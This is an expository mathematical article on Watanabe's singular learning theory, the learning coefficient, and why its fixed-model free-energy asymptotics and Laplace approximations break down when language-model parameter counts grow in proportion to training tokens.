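# Watanabe's free-energy asymptotics in single-epoch language-model pretraining

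## The free-energy formula and the way language models are pretrained

Singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics, describes how Bayesian learning behaves when different parameter settings of a model can give the same predictions, as happens in nearly every neural network. Sumio Watanabe, of the Tokyo Institute of Technology, developed it from the late 1990s on. Its central result is an asymptotic formula for the *free energy*, which measures how well a model, averaged over all its possible parameter settings, predicts a sample. The formula has a loss term proportional to the sample size and a complexity term proportional to the logarithm of the sample size. The multiplier of the logarithm is the *learning coefficient*, λ.

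Researchers in AI alignment took an interest in the formula because two networks can fit their training data equally well but work differently inside, and then behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. According to Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, the formula appeals to them because, among equally accurate solutions, Bayesian learning puts more and more weight on those with the smallest λ, so the geometry of the loss would determine which one it favors. Large language models are an obvious case where such a result would be useful, but developers train them under conditions far from those of Watanabe's proof. They mostly go through the text once, change the mix of text during training, and build bigger models when they have more text.

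### Model, prior and free energy

A statistical model gives each possible observation x a probability p(x|w) that depends on a list of d parameters, w. For a neural network, w is the list of all its weights. The samples X₁, …, Xₙ come from a true distribution q, which nobody knows. The log loss measures how badly a setting w predicts them:

Lₙ(w) = −(1/n) [log p(X₁|w) + … + log p(Xₙ|w)]

The unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. L(w), without the subscript, is the expected loss on a fresh sample. It cannot fall below the entropy of q, which measures the inherent unpredictability of the data. The setting w₀ minimizes L(w), and K(w) = L(w) − L(w₀) is the excess loss of any other setting w.

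A Bayesian learner does not commit to a single w. It starts from a prior φ(w), a probability density over settings, and reweights each setting by the probability that the setting gave to the data. The result, the posterior, is proportional to φ(w) e^(−nLₙ(w)). The free energy is minus the logarithm of the constant that normalizes it:

Fₙ = −log ∫ e^(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw

The integral is the probability the model assigns to the whole sample before anyone chooses a parameter. Statisticians use it to compare models because a single excellent parameter setting in a large model adds little to the integral if the prior puts almost no weight near that setting.

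For regular models, the answer has been standard since Gideon Schwarz published the Bayesian information criterion in 1978. A model is regular if different parameters always give different predictions and the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the predictions respond to small changes in w, is positive definite. The expected loss is then bowl-shaped around w₀. After n samples, the posterior is concentrated in a ball of radius about n^(−1/2), whose prior volume is about n^(−d/2). Minus the log of that volume is (d/2) log n, or (1/2) log n for each of the d parameters.

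Neural networks break both conditions. Levine points out that if one column of a weight matrix is zero, the matching row of the matrix before it can take any values without changing the output. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) show in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* that in feedforward networks with ReLU units (which output zero for any negative input), the Fisher matrix is degenerate at every nontrivial setting of the weights. The loss therefore has flat directions, so the Gaussian approximation behind (d/2) log n doesn't hold.

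### Counting the near-optimal settings

Watanabe's replacement for d/2 comes from a volume. Let V(ε) be the prior probability of all settings whose excess loss K(w) is at most ε. If K is analytic and the prior is smooth and positive, then as ε goes to zero

V(ε) ~ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

for some constant c. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, always a positive rational number, and the integer m is its *multiplicity*. A regular model has λ = d/2 and m = 1.

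Levine works through two simple cases with uniform priors. The first has one parameter, with K(w) = w² on the interval from −1 to 1. K is at most ε on an interval of length 2√ε, so V(ε) = √ε and λ = 1/2, which equals d/2. The second has two parameters, with K(a, b) = a²b² and both a and b between −1 and 1. The loss is zero wherever a = 0 or b = 0, so the best settings form a cross instead of a point. The region where |ab| ≤ √ε has prior probability √ε (1 + ½ log 1/ε). The exponent λ is still 1/2, although d/2 is now 1, and the logarithm makes m = 2.

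At ε = 0.0001, about 5.6 percent of the square is near-optimal for a²b², compared with 0.008 percent for the ordinary bowl a² + b².

When K is a sum of squares of only some of the coordinates, λ is half the number of those coordinates, so Murfet and colleagues treat 2λ as an effective parameter count. 2λ need not be a whole number. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, computes λ = 3/4 for a small network with three parameters and K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴, whereas d/2 is 3/2. To find λ, one changes variables until K becomes a single product of powers, u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d). The change of variables contributes a volume factor u₁^(h₁) ⋯ u_d^(h_d), and each variable with k above zero has the exponent (h + 1)/(2k). The smallest exponent over all the coordinate patches is λ, and m is the number of variables within a patch that tie for it. K = a²b² is already a product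 of powers, and both variables have exponent 1/2, so m = 2. Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 theorem on resolving singularities guarantees that suitable variables always exist, but they can be hard to find. As of 2024, according to Furman and Lau (2024) in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, nobody had calculated λ for any deep nonlinear network.

λ can also be interpreted as a number of bits. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, consider how much information it takes to specify the set of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. Once ε is small, halving it takes λ more bits.

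The free energy follows from the volume if we ignore sampling noise by replacing Lₙ with its average L. Taking out the factor for the best achievable loss leaves ∫ e^(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw. Settings with K far above 1/n contribute almost nothing to this integral, while those with K well below 1/n contribute nearly their full prior weight. The integral therefore equals V(1/n) up to a constant factor, and minus its logarithm is λ log n − (m−1) log log n plus a constant. For a million samples, computing the integral directly gives a minus logarithm of 5.0 nats for a²b², 7.0 for w², and 14.1 for the two-parameter bowl.

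### The theorem and its hypotheses

With real samples the loss is noisy, and the hard part of Watanabe's proof is to show that the noise adds only a bounded amount. The theorem is

Fₙ = nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + Oₚ(1)

where Oₚ(1) stands for a random remainder that stays bounded in probability as n grows. That bound can depend on everything else in the problem: the model, the truth, the prior, and d. The logarithms themselves grow very slowly. At 33 trillion samples, log n is about 31 and log log n about 3.4.

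A companion result concerns prediction. Average the model's predictions over the posterior, and let Gₙ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to that average, meaning the extra loss per fresh sample compared with knowing q. If the model can represent q exactly, then

E[Gₙ] = λ/n + o(1/n)

so the number that prices complexity in the free energy also sets the rate at which the learner's remaining error dies away. (The two are connected because the free energy is a running total of prediction losses.) The result belongs to the posterior average. Murfet and colleagues note that a single best-fit setting has expected error C/n, where C equals λ in regular models but is generally larger in singular ones.

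The proof rests on five hypotheses:

1. **A fixed model.** The number of parameters d, the architecture and the prior stay the same while n goes to infinity.
2. **A compact parameter set.** The weights range over a closed, bounded region whose boundary comes from analytic functions. A best setting w₀ lies in the interior, where the prior is positive.
3. **An analytic log-likelihood.** The log ratio f(x, w) = log p(x|w₀) − log p(x|w) equals its Taylor series in w near every point, and has enough finite moments. ReLU units, with their kink at zero, violate this. The smooth activation functions common in recent transformers do not.
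4. **Relatively finite variance.** All the best settings make the same predictions, and near them the average of f is at least some positive constant times the average of f².
5. **Independent samples from one distribution.** Each Xᵢ comes from the same q, and none depends on the others.

Lau and colleagues stress that such conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and that mathematicians can often relax them case by case. If a condition is violated, the conclusion is therefore no longer guaranteed, but it may still hold.

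Relatively finite variance is the least intuitive condition and possibly the most awkward for text. It holds automatically if some setting of the model reproduces q exactly, or if the problem is regular. Watanabe writes that it fails in general when the model is singular and cannot reproduce q, as is surely the case for a transformer trained on human writing. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear whether the condition is reasonable for real data.

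A one-parameter example shows what can go wrong. Suppose f varies from sample to sample in proportion to w, while its average grows only as w⁴. (This cannot happen when the model contains the true distribution, because the average of f near w₀ is then about half the average of f².) Over n samples, the noise contributes about √n·w and the systematic penalty n·w⁴. They balance near w = n^(−1/6), where both have size n^(1/3). The noise then adds a term of order n^(1/3) to the free energy, which eventually becomes much larger than λ log n.

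The optimizer is not on the list because the theorem is about Bayesian averaging, which doesn't involve one. Language-model developers run some variant of gradient descent and keep one setting of the weights. Levine considers it an open problem whether gradient descent selects the same solutions.

### One coefficient for each region

The formula also applies to pieces of the parameter space, and most uses in alignment depend on this local form. Take a setting w₁ with the lowest expected loss in a small ball around it, and restrict the free-energy integral to that ball B. Then

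Fₙ(B) = nLₙ(w₁) + λ(w₁) log n − (m(w₁)−1) log log n + Oₚ(1)

where the *local learning coefficient* λ(w₁) is the volume exponent inside the ball. Lau and colleagues need relatively finite variance to hold there, plus one further condition: no equally good setting in the ball may have a smaller coefficient than w₁. The λ of the whole model is the smallest of the local coefficients among the best settings.

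A region's share of the posterior is proportional to e^(−Fₙ(B)). Because regions can differ in both loss and λ, the region with the lower loss may not have the larger share at finite n. *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam’s Razor*, an exposition for alignment researchers, includes a one-parameter toy model in which a slightly worse but flatter region holds most of the posterior at first but loses it as n grows. This crossover was computed by numerical integration over the two regions, which is infeasible for a model with a billion parameters.

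For real networks, researchers estimate λ(w₁) by sampling. Starting from the trained weights, they take noisy gradient steps, with the data's influence scaled down by a factor of log n and a quadratic penalty keeping the weights near w₁. They record how far the loss rises on average. Furman and Lau tested the method on deep linear networks, which stack matrices with no nonlinearity between them and whose exact λ is known. The estimates matched theory for networks of up to 100 million parameters. Because the experimenters generated the true parameters themselves, this is good evidence that the sampler works when the model contains the true distribution.

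### Pretraining

Pretraining is the first and longest stage in making a language model. Developers collect text and split it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models with a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. The network takes the tokens so far and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Its loss is minus the log of the probability it gave to the actual next token. Since the probability of a document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before, summing the loss over a document gives minus the log probability of the whole document. So pretraining minimizes the same kind of log loss that appears in Watanabe's formula. Tokens in a document depend on each other, so it is less clear what counts as one sample, but here n is the number of tokens.

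The network processes the text in large batches and adjusts its weights after each one. In DeepSeek's largest run, the batches grew to 94.4 million tokens, which implies at least about 350,000 updates. Each piece of text is generally used once. DeepSeek, for example, assembled a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens and trained one model on 32 trillion tokens and another on 33 trillion. When good text is scarce, developers may prefer rewriting it to repeating it. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of reading notes on a Moonshot AI model, describes rephrased passages of factual text and mathematics rewritten as study notes.

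The data stream also changes during training. DeepSeek began with sequences of about 4,000 tokens, lengthened them in stages to a million, and added records of AI agents at work partway through.

Model size grows with the data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the best way to divide a fixed computing budget between parameters and tokens is to use roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Researchers still use this ratio as a default. The experiments in *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) follow it explicitly, with about 20 billion tokens for a model with a billion active parameters. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) trains ordinary networks of 82 million, 194 million and 998 million parameters on 1.6, 4 and 20 billion tokens. In such a series, the number of parameters d is always about n/20, where n is the number of tokens, so n cannot go to infinity while d stays fixed.

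### Two meanings of "overparameterized"

People call large neural networks overparameterized in two separate senses. One is that a model has more parameters than training samples. In this setting, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues observed that networks can reach zero training error even on random labels. Levine quotes the counting result behind this observation, which is that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n points in d dimensions.

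In singular learning theory, "overparameterized" more naturally means that a model has more parameters than are needed to represent the true distribution. Changing the parameters in some directions then leaves the best predictions unchanged, and λ falls below d/2. Murfet and colleagues found in small networks that λ decreases as the true distribution becomes simpler relative to the model.

Neither property implies the other. With a million samples, the a²b² model has 500,000 samples per parameter, but it still has more parameters than are needed to represent the true distribution. A linear regression with 200 nonzero coefficients and only 100 observations is short of data, but with independent inputs it is a regular model, with λ = d/2 = 100.

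Published figures are enough to check whether language models have more parameters than samples, but most large models now have two parameter counts. These models use a *mixture of experts*, which means they contain many parallel blocks of weights and send each token through only a few. Reports therefore give a total count and a much smaller active count. In Watanabe's formula, d is the total, because every expert's weights are coordinates of w. The table adds three models to those already mentioned. *Kimi K2* (2025) is Moonshot's technical report on its model of the same name. The figures for Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B come from *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026). *EMO* (2026) describes a research model, whose token count here includes a short final phase with a falling learning rate. The two unnamed models are the largest ordinary network and the largest sparse network in *Data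 Scarcity and Model Sparsity*.

| Model | Total parameters (d) | Active parameters | Training tokens (n) | n/d | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5 billion | 3.3 billion | about 36 trillion | 1,180 | 10,900 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 113 | 2,460 |
| EMO | 14 billion | 1 billion | 1.05 trillion | 75 | 1,050 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 21 | 670 |
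| Ordinary research model | 998 million | 998 million | 20 billion | 20 | 20 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 15.5 | 484 |
| Sparse research model | 8.5 billion | 998 million | 20 billion | 2.4 | 20 |

Tokens outnumber parameters in every row, by a factor of about 2 to more than 1,000. For the biggest models, this factor is much smaller than the active parameter counts suggest. Kimi (2026) put Moonshot's next model, K3, at 2.8 trillion parameters. K3 would have more parameters than tokens only if it were trained on less than a fifth as many tokens as K2.

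The exceptions are more likely to come from repeating data. If the sparse research model's 20 billion training tokens were four passes over 5 billion distinct tokens, the model would have more parameters than distinct tokens.

It is harder to say whether language models have more parameters than the truth needs, because nobody knows the true distribution of text and no existing network reproduces it exactly. Here, "needs" has to mean what the architecture needs to make its best possible predictions. A standard transformer has some redundancy whatever the text. Each attention head (a unit that carries information from one position to another) contains a value matrix and an output matrix, and only their product affects the result, so inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between them changes nothing. For a head of dimension 128 in a network of width 4,096, the pair's roughly one million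 weights can therefore change in 16,384 independent directions without affecting the output, about 1.6 percent of the total.

That makes the model singular and puts λ strictly below d/2, but only slightly. The other continuous symmetries of a standard transformer are no larger relative to d. If λ is far below d/2 in a language model, most of the gap must come from weights that can vary without changing the best predictions of this particular text, and we can't determine how many of those there are from the architecture alone.

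## Why the ordering of terms fails when parameters grow with data

As the sample grows, each term of Watanabe's formula becomes much larger than the next, but only if the model stays fixed. When the model grows along with the data, as in a series trained at 20 tokens per parameter, the remainder can grow as fast as the complexity term, λ log n. Even an exact value of λ for a language model would therefore not give its free energy.

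### What the remainder can contain

Both the bound on the Oₚ(1) remainder and the sample size needed for it to hold can depend on d. For regular models, Levine gives the remainder's limiting distribution as C − ½χ²_d, where χ²_d is the sum of the squares of d independent standard normal variables and has mean d. In a regular model with 70 billion parameters, the random part alone would average about −35 billion nats, with a standard deviation of about 190,000. This is consistent with the theorem because the number stays the same as n grows.

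The constant C includes half the log of the Fisher information in each of the d directions, minus the log of the prior density at the true parameters. Because the Fisher terms are summed over all d directions, C need not stay small as d grows.

### A regression with an exact answer

Suppose each label is a noisy weighted sum of d inputs, yᵢ = w·xᵢ + noise, where the noise has variance 1. Each input has mean square 1 over the sample, and the inputs are orthogonal to each other, so each weight can be estimated separately. The true weights are drawn from the prior, which gives each weight an independent normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d. This variance keeps the signal w·x about as large as the noise for any d.

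This is a regular model with λ = d/2, and its average free energy has a closed form. Before the learner sees any labels, the prior and the noise together imply a joint normal distribution for all n of them. In n − d directions the labels contain only noise, with variance 1. In the other d directions the weights add a variance of n/d. Minus the log of a normal density contains half the log of each variance, and its other terms match, on average, those for the true weights. So the complexity cost, meaning the average free energy minus the average loss of the true weights, is exactly

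(d/2) log(1 + n/d)

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their recipe of 20 tokens per parameter by training Chinchilla, a language model with d = 7×10¹⁰ parameters, on n = 1.4×10¹² tokens. For a regression of that size, with labels in place of tokens, the cost splits up as follows.

| Part of the cost | Nats per parameter | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| ½ log n, the leading term | 13.98 | 0.699 |
| −½ log d | −12.49 | −0.624 |
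| ½ log(1 + d/n) | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Exact cost | 1.52 | 0.076 |

The leading term overstates the excess free energy ninefold. Nearly all of the difference is −(d/2) log d, which does not depend on n and so is part of the "constant" in the fixed-model theorem. This term comes from the prior, whose density at a typical true weight vector is about (d/2πe)^(d/2). The negative log of that density contains −(d/2) log d.

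The leading term gives 0.70 nats per token, which is impossible here. A learner that ignores all the labels it has seen and predicts each new one from the prior has predictive variance 2, whereas the true weights would give variance 1. Its excess loss is therefore ½ log 2, or 0.35 nats per label, and a Bayesian learner can't do worse than that on average.

The ratio of the exact complexity term to (d/2) log n has a different limit when d is fixed than when d grows with n. With d fixed, the ratio tends to 1, as the theorem requires, but the two agree within 10 percent only once n reaches about d¹⁰, which is roughly 10¹⁰⁸ tokens for 70 billion parameters. With n = 20d, the ratio is log 21 / log n, which tends to 0. The exact complexity term is then 0.076n, so it grows in proportion to the loss term and never becomes negligible beside it. The supposed leading term, (d/2) log n, becomes n log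 n / 40, which would eventually exceed the loss term.

This result depends on a prior that keeps the signal moderate. With a prior variance of 1 per weight, the complexity term would be (d/2) log(1 + n) and the leading term would be right, but that prior implies a signal about 260,000 times larger than the noise. Each direction's contribution depends on the product of n, the information per sample and the prior variance. If the signal has to stay moderate, the average of that product over the d directions cannot be much more than n/d. For a given average, the complexity term is largest when the product is the same in every direction. The next section covers unequal directions, which make it smaller.

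The ordering also fails for singular models. Suppose a model has d/2 independent pairs of parameters, each with the loss a²b² from the earlier example, and K is the average over the pairs. With uniform priors, λ is d/4 and the multiplicity m is d/2 + 1. At Chinchilla's size, the terms λ log n − (m−1) log log n come to 10.7 nats per pair. Computing the integral directly, again without sampling noise, gives 0.93 nats per pair. The reason is the same as in the regression: the data provide only n/(d/2) = 40 samples' worth of information about each pair, so the relevant logarithm is log 40, not log n.

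### Keeping the constant

An obvious repair is to stop hiding the constant. For regular models, Laplace's method does this. It replaces the function in the exponent by the quadratic bowl that fits it best at the minimum, and then evaluates the resulting Gaussian integral exactly:

∫ e^(−nz(w)) dw ≈ e^(−nz(w₀)) (2π/n)^(d/2) / √(det H)

Here z is the average loss including the prior term, w₀ is now the minimum of z, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of z at w₀. The Bayesian information criterion simplifies this further by dropping the determinant and the prior density. In the regression above, z is exactly quadratic, so Laplace's method is exact for every n and d. In other models, its error comes from the non-quadratic part of z.

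Katsevich (2024), in *The Laplace asymptotic expansion in high dimensions*, proved that the classical series of corrections to the Laplace approximation can remain valid when d grows with n. For fixed d, the corrections shrink like 1/n, 1/n² and so on. When d grows, the coefficient of the kth correction can be as large as d^(2k), so d²/n must be small.

One of Katsevich's examples has corrections of exactly this size:

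z(w) = |w|²/2 + |w|⁴/24

Under the Gaussian approximation, each coordinate of w has variance 1/n, so |w|² is close to d/n. The quartic part of the exponent is then about n(d/n)²/24, or d²/(24n). The contributions from the d coordinates all have the same sign, so they do not average out.

For a model of Chinchilla's size, d²/n is 3.5 billion, so the estimate d²/(24n) is 146 million nats. A direct calculation gives 145 million, and is easy here because the integrand depends only on the length of w. Laplace's method would therefore overstate the integral by a factor of e^(145 million).

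The condition that d²/n be small is also incomplete, because Katsevich's bounds contain factors that depend on the model. These factors measure the third and higher derivatives of z relative to its curvature, and they may grow with d. Katsevich's *Improved dimension dependence in the Bernstein-von Mises Theorem* (2024) contains a case close to language, estimating the probabilities of d + 1 possible outcomes from n independent draws. The squared bound on the distance between the posterior and a normal distribution is d²/n divided by the smallest true probability. Since that probability is at most 1/(d+1), the bound is useful only if d³ is well below n.

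For word frequencies with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and 1.4 trillion draws, d²/n is only 0.012, but d³/n is about 1,500, so the theorem guarantees nothing even for a model that only counts tokens. The true error may be much smaller, since the bound covers the worst case. For logistic regression with random normal inputs, by contrast, Katsevich showed that the model-dependent factor stays below a fixed constant with high probability.

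A later result gets closer to the parameter-to-data ratios of language-model training by approximating the logarithm of the integral rather than the integral. Katsevich and Katsevich (2026), in *High-dimensional Laplace asymptotics up to the concentration threshold*, observe that the integral differs from Laplace's value by a factor of roughly e^(O(d²/n)). When d²/n is large, no fixed number of added corrections can reproduce this factor, but taking the logarithm turns it into a single term of order d²/n. Their corrections to the logarithm have sizes d²/n, d³/n², d⁴/n³ and so on. Stopping before the Lth correction leaves an error of order d^(L+1)/n^L, so with a large enough L the approximation remains accurate even when d grows almost as fast as n.

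A constant ratio of n to d lies just outside this range. With n = 20d, the error after L − 1 corrections is of order d/20^L, which grows in proportion to d for any fixed L. The expansion fails because the posterior no longer concentrates at a point. In the regression, where the true weight vector has length 1, a typical posterior sample lies about 0.22 from the posterior mean, and this distance stays the same as n and d grow together. Derivatives at a single point can't be expected to describe the loss that far away. Katsevich and Katsevich note that a constant ratio requires entirely different techniques. Theories built for the joint limit address this case.

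### Absolute and relative accuracy

Whether an error of 145 million nats matters depends on how the free energy is used. The error is enormous for comparing two solutions, because posterior odds depend exponentially on the difference in free energy. An error of 10 nats in that difference changes the odds by a factor of 22,000. Getting the odds roughly right requires knowing the difference to within about one nat, no matter how large the model is.

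Part of the error may cancel, because two regions of the same network share n, d and the prior. But corrections of 145 million nats would have to agree to about one part in 145 million to leave an error of less than one nat. If both regions are regular, their (d/2) log n terms also cancel, so the odds depend on their losses and on quantities included in the Oₚ(1) term, such as the determinants of their second-derivative matrices.

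For other purposes, the error only needs to be small relative to d log n. At Chinchilla's size, (d/2) log n is 979 billion nats, and the quartic error is 0.015 percent of that. This error amounts to 0.0001 nats per training token, which hardly matters for estimating how much complexity adds to the average loss. At a constant ratio, Laplace's method can thus give a good estimate of the total complexity penalty in a regular model without giving reliable odds.

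The bare formula (d/2) log n is much less accurate. In the regression it gives 979 billion nats, while the true value is 107 billion, so it fails even the relative standard. The error comes from omitting a term of size d log d, which at 20 tokens per parameter is nearly as large as d log n. None of it comes from d²/n, because the loss is exactly quadratic.

This also reduces the gain from a simpler solution. In the regression, dropping a weight without affecting the predictions saves about 1.5 nats instead of 14.

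### Degenerate minima

All of these Laplace theorems assume that z has a unique minimum and positive curvature in every direction there. Neural networks violate both assumptions. Swapping two hidden units gives another parameter setting with the same loss, but having several equal minima might be manageable because one can count such copies and add up their contributions. Flat directions, such as the continuous symmetries of an attention head, are a more serious problem because the curvature of the loss along them is zero.

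The model-dependent factors in Katsevich's bounds can grow quickly as a direction becomes flat. The factor for third derivatives divides them by the curvature to the power 3/2, and the factor for fourth derivatives divides them by the curvature squared. If the curvature in some direction falls to a hundredth while the higher derivatives there stay the same, their contributions to these factors grow 1,000-fold and 10,000-fold. At zero curvature the bounds become infinite. A prior can restore some curvature, but then the result depends heavily on that prior.

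It would be useful to have a version of Watanabe's theorem that controls the remainder for all d at once, but none seems to have appeared. Recent statements still start from a fixed model. The appendix to *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026), for instance, fixes the dimension and a compact parameter set before taking n to infinity. Furman and Lau, who study large neural networks, also state the theorem for a given model and leave an O(1) term in the average free energy.

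A uniform version would also need the constant c in the formula for the volume V(ε) and a threshold for how small ε must be before that formula is accurate. λ and m do not determine either one. Both depend on the change of variables that resolves the singularities, and mathematicians have to find a new one for each model. The example with d/2 pairs shows that the threshold can determine whether the limiting formula and its log n term apply, since 40 samples per pair are too few.

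### Counting only the directions the data determine

The main way to relax the conditions on d is to replace it with a smaller number. Spokoiny (2022), in *Dimension free non-asymptotic bounds on the accuracy of high dimensional Laplace approximation*, defines an *effective dimension*

p_G = tr(D² (D² + G²)⁻¹)

where D² is the curvature that the data contribute to the log posterior and G² is the curvature that a Gaussian prior contributes. If the two matrices share their principal directions, each direction counts as its data curvature divided by the total. A direction that the data determine sharply counts as nearly 1, one in which data and prior contribute equally as ½, and one that the data barely touch as almost nothing. The sum can stay moderate even when the number of parameters is infinite.

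Spokoiny's error bounds replace the d in earlier bounds with p_G. The posterior concentrates near its peak if p_G is well below n, and it is close to a normal distribution if p_G³ is well below n. The prior is essential here because it keeps p_G small, whereas in the classical theory its influence fades as data accumulate. The regression also depended on the prior, with a penalty of 14 nats per parameter under one prior and 1.5 under another.

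These results require the log-likelihood to be concave, and so the loss to be convex, at least where the prior puts nearly all its mass. Spokoiny acknowledges that global concavity is unrealistic for deep neural networks, and relaxes this requirement only for certain inverse problems with a good starting guess available.

*Mixed Laplace approximation for marginal posterior and Bayesian inference in error-in-operator model* (Spokoiny, 2023) describes the requirement that d³ be below n as seemingly impossible to relax in general, but shows that d² below n is enough for the distribution of a few of the parameters. *Tight Bounds on the Laplace Approximation Accuracy in High Dimensions* (Katsevich, 2023) refines a bound that other researchers obtained the year before. It finds that the full posterior's distance from the normal approximation is of order d/√n, so d² below n is enough there too.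 The improvement comes from analyzing the cubic part of the loss more closely. In the worst direction this part is large enough to require d³ below n, but it is much smaller at a typical point of a high-dimensional Gaussian.

Katsevich also proved a matching lower bound for an idealized logistic regression, which shows that the square cannot be improved in general. Numerical calculations gave the same result for a version with finite data. But these bounds use the full d rather than the effective dimension, so they don't simply replace Spokoiny's.

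Spokoiny guessed that some non-Gaussian approximation to the posterior might still work when p_G³ exceeds n but p_G does not. Katsevich and Katsevich have since constructed one for regular problems with d well below n, by passing normal random variables through explicit polynomials.

None of this helps much at the scale of language models unless the effective dimension p_G is tiny. With n = 1.4 trillion tokens, p_G³ is below n only if p_G is under about 11,000, which is one direction in six million for a model of Chinchilla's size. Even if only p_G² had to be below n, the limit would be about 1.2 million. In the regression, the data contribute a curvature of n in every direction and the prior contributes d, so each direction adds n/(n + d) = 20/21 to the effective dimension, which comes to about 67 billion.

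The derivative of the exact complexity term with respect to log n is dn/(2(n+d)), or half the effective dimension. At 20 tokens per parameter, this is 0.476d, only 5 percent below λ = d/2. The fixed-model formula therefore gives nearly the right rate of growth with more data, but it overstates the complexity term itself by a factor of nine.

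## The learning coefficient at the resolution the data allow

In the regression of the previous section, the data were equally informative about every weight. In most models, however, the predictions change a great deal when the parameters move in some directions and hardly at all in others. A nearly flat direction adds almost nothing to the complexity term until the sample is large enough for the direction's effect on the predictions to be detectable, so at finite n the term can grow much more slowly than λ log n.

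### What n samples can resolve

With n samples, the data can distinguish the best setting w₀ from another setting only if the other setting's excess loss K is above roughly 1/n. The log of the probability ratio between the two settings over all n samples has mean nK. If the model contains the true distribution and K is small, that log ratio fluctuates by about √(2nK). With a million samples and K = 10⁻⁵, the mean is 10 nats and the fluctuation is 4.5, so the data typically favor w₀ by thousands to one. With K = 10⁻⁸, the mean is 0.01 nats and the fluctuation is 0.14, so the posterior odds stay close to the prior odds.

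The free energy tracks V(1/n), whereas λ describes V(ε) as ε goes to zero. If the loss has structure finer than 1/n, V(ε) can behave very differently near ε = 1/n than in that limit. *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* draws the same distinction, noting that the coefficient describes the limit of infinite n but researchers estimate it at finite n.

*A scale-dependent notion of effective dimension* (2020) turns this into a counting rule. It measures distances between parameter settings by the Fisher information and counts the cubes of side 1/√n needed to cover the model, so a direction in which the model's length is less than 1/√n adds nothing to the count.

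The effective learning coefficient λ(n) is the slope of the complexity cost against log n at a given n. It has an exact formula when the loss is quadratic. Take the regression again, but let the ith input have mean square sᵢ, and give each weight a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. The excess loss is then ½ Σ sᵢ(wᵢ − w₀ᵢ)². By the same calculation as before, the ith weight adds a variance of nsᵢ to the labels in its own direction, so the average complexity cost is

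C(n) = ½ Σ log(1 + nsᵢ)

Differentiating with respect to log n, which is the same as multiplying the derivative in n by n, gives

λ(n) = ½ Σ nsᵢ/(1 + nsᵢ)

This is half of Spokoiny's effective dimension, so a well-determined direction adds nearly ½ and a barely visible one almost nothing.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) credits the formula to David MacKay, who in 1992 used twice this sum as the effective number of well-determined parameters. Statisticians call the doubled sum the degrees of freedom of a ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. *Bayesian Effective Dimension from Information Growth* (Banerjee, 2025) proves that these degrees of freedom equal the rate at which twice the information about the weights grows with the log of the signal-to-noise ratio.

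### Directions that fade as a power law

Suppose sᵢ = i^(−a) with a above 1. The total signal then stays bounded however many directions the model has. (For a = 2 the sᵢ sum to at most 1.64.) If d is large enough, an integral approximates the sum:

λ(n) ≈ ½ ∫₀^∞ dx/(1 + xᵃ/n) = [π/(2a sin(π/a))] n^(1/a)

Integrating this over log n multiplies it by a, so the complexity cost is

C(n) ≈ [π/(2 sin(π/a))] n^(1/a)

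This is a power of n, not a logarithm. The approximation holds until n nears dᵃ, when the data begin to resolve the flattest direction, whose curvature is d^(−a). The complexity term grows as (d/2) log n only after that point.

A model with a = 2 and a million parameters, trained on 100 million samples, has 100 samples per parameter, five times the compute-optimal ratio for language models. Only the first 10,000 directions have nsᵢ above 1. They contribute about 3,930 to λ(n), and the other 990,000 contribute about 3,870. The total is about 7,800, whereas the limit d/2 is 500,000. Bringing λ(n) within 10 percent of its limit would take 2.8 trillion samples, or 2.8 million per parameter.

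The complexity cost is about 15,650 nats, whereas (d/2) log n is 9.2 million. The fixed-model expansion leaves out a constant, here ½ Σ log sᵢ, which is −12.8 million. Adding this constant to (d/2) log n gives −3.6 million nats, although the true cost cannot be negative.

Replacing λ with λ(n) in Watanabe's formula gives the wrong value for the accumulated information. In this example, λ(n) log n is about 144,000 nats, nine times the true value, because the slope λ(n) was much smaller when n was smaller. The accumulated information is the integral of λ(n) with respect to log n, so measuring the slope only at the end of training doesn't determine it. For the same reason, two quantities called effective dimension can differ. Banerjee defines it as twice the accumulated information divided by log n, which is about 1,700 here, while twice the slope is 15,600. Both approach d as n grows.

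The slope does determine the learner's current error. The expected excess loss on the next sample is about λ(n)/n, or 0.00008 nats, whereas the limiting formula λ/n gives 0.005. With a = 2, this error falls as 1/√n instead of 1/n, and measured learning curves can be compared with that prediction.

A language model's distance from its limit would depend heavily on a. In a series trained at 20 tokens per parameter, n = 20d exceeds dᵃ only if d is below 20^(1/(a−1)). That threshold is 20 parameters for a = 2 and 3.2 million for a = 1.2. For a = 1.1 it is 10 trillion, so every model in the earlier table would fall below it. But for any a above 1, making the models bigger at a constant ratio of tokens to parameters eventually moves them away from the fixed-model regime.

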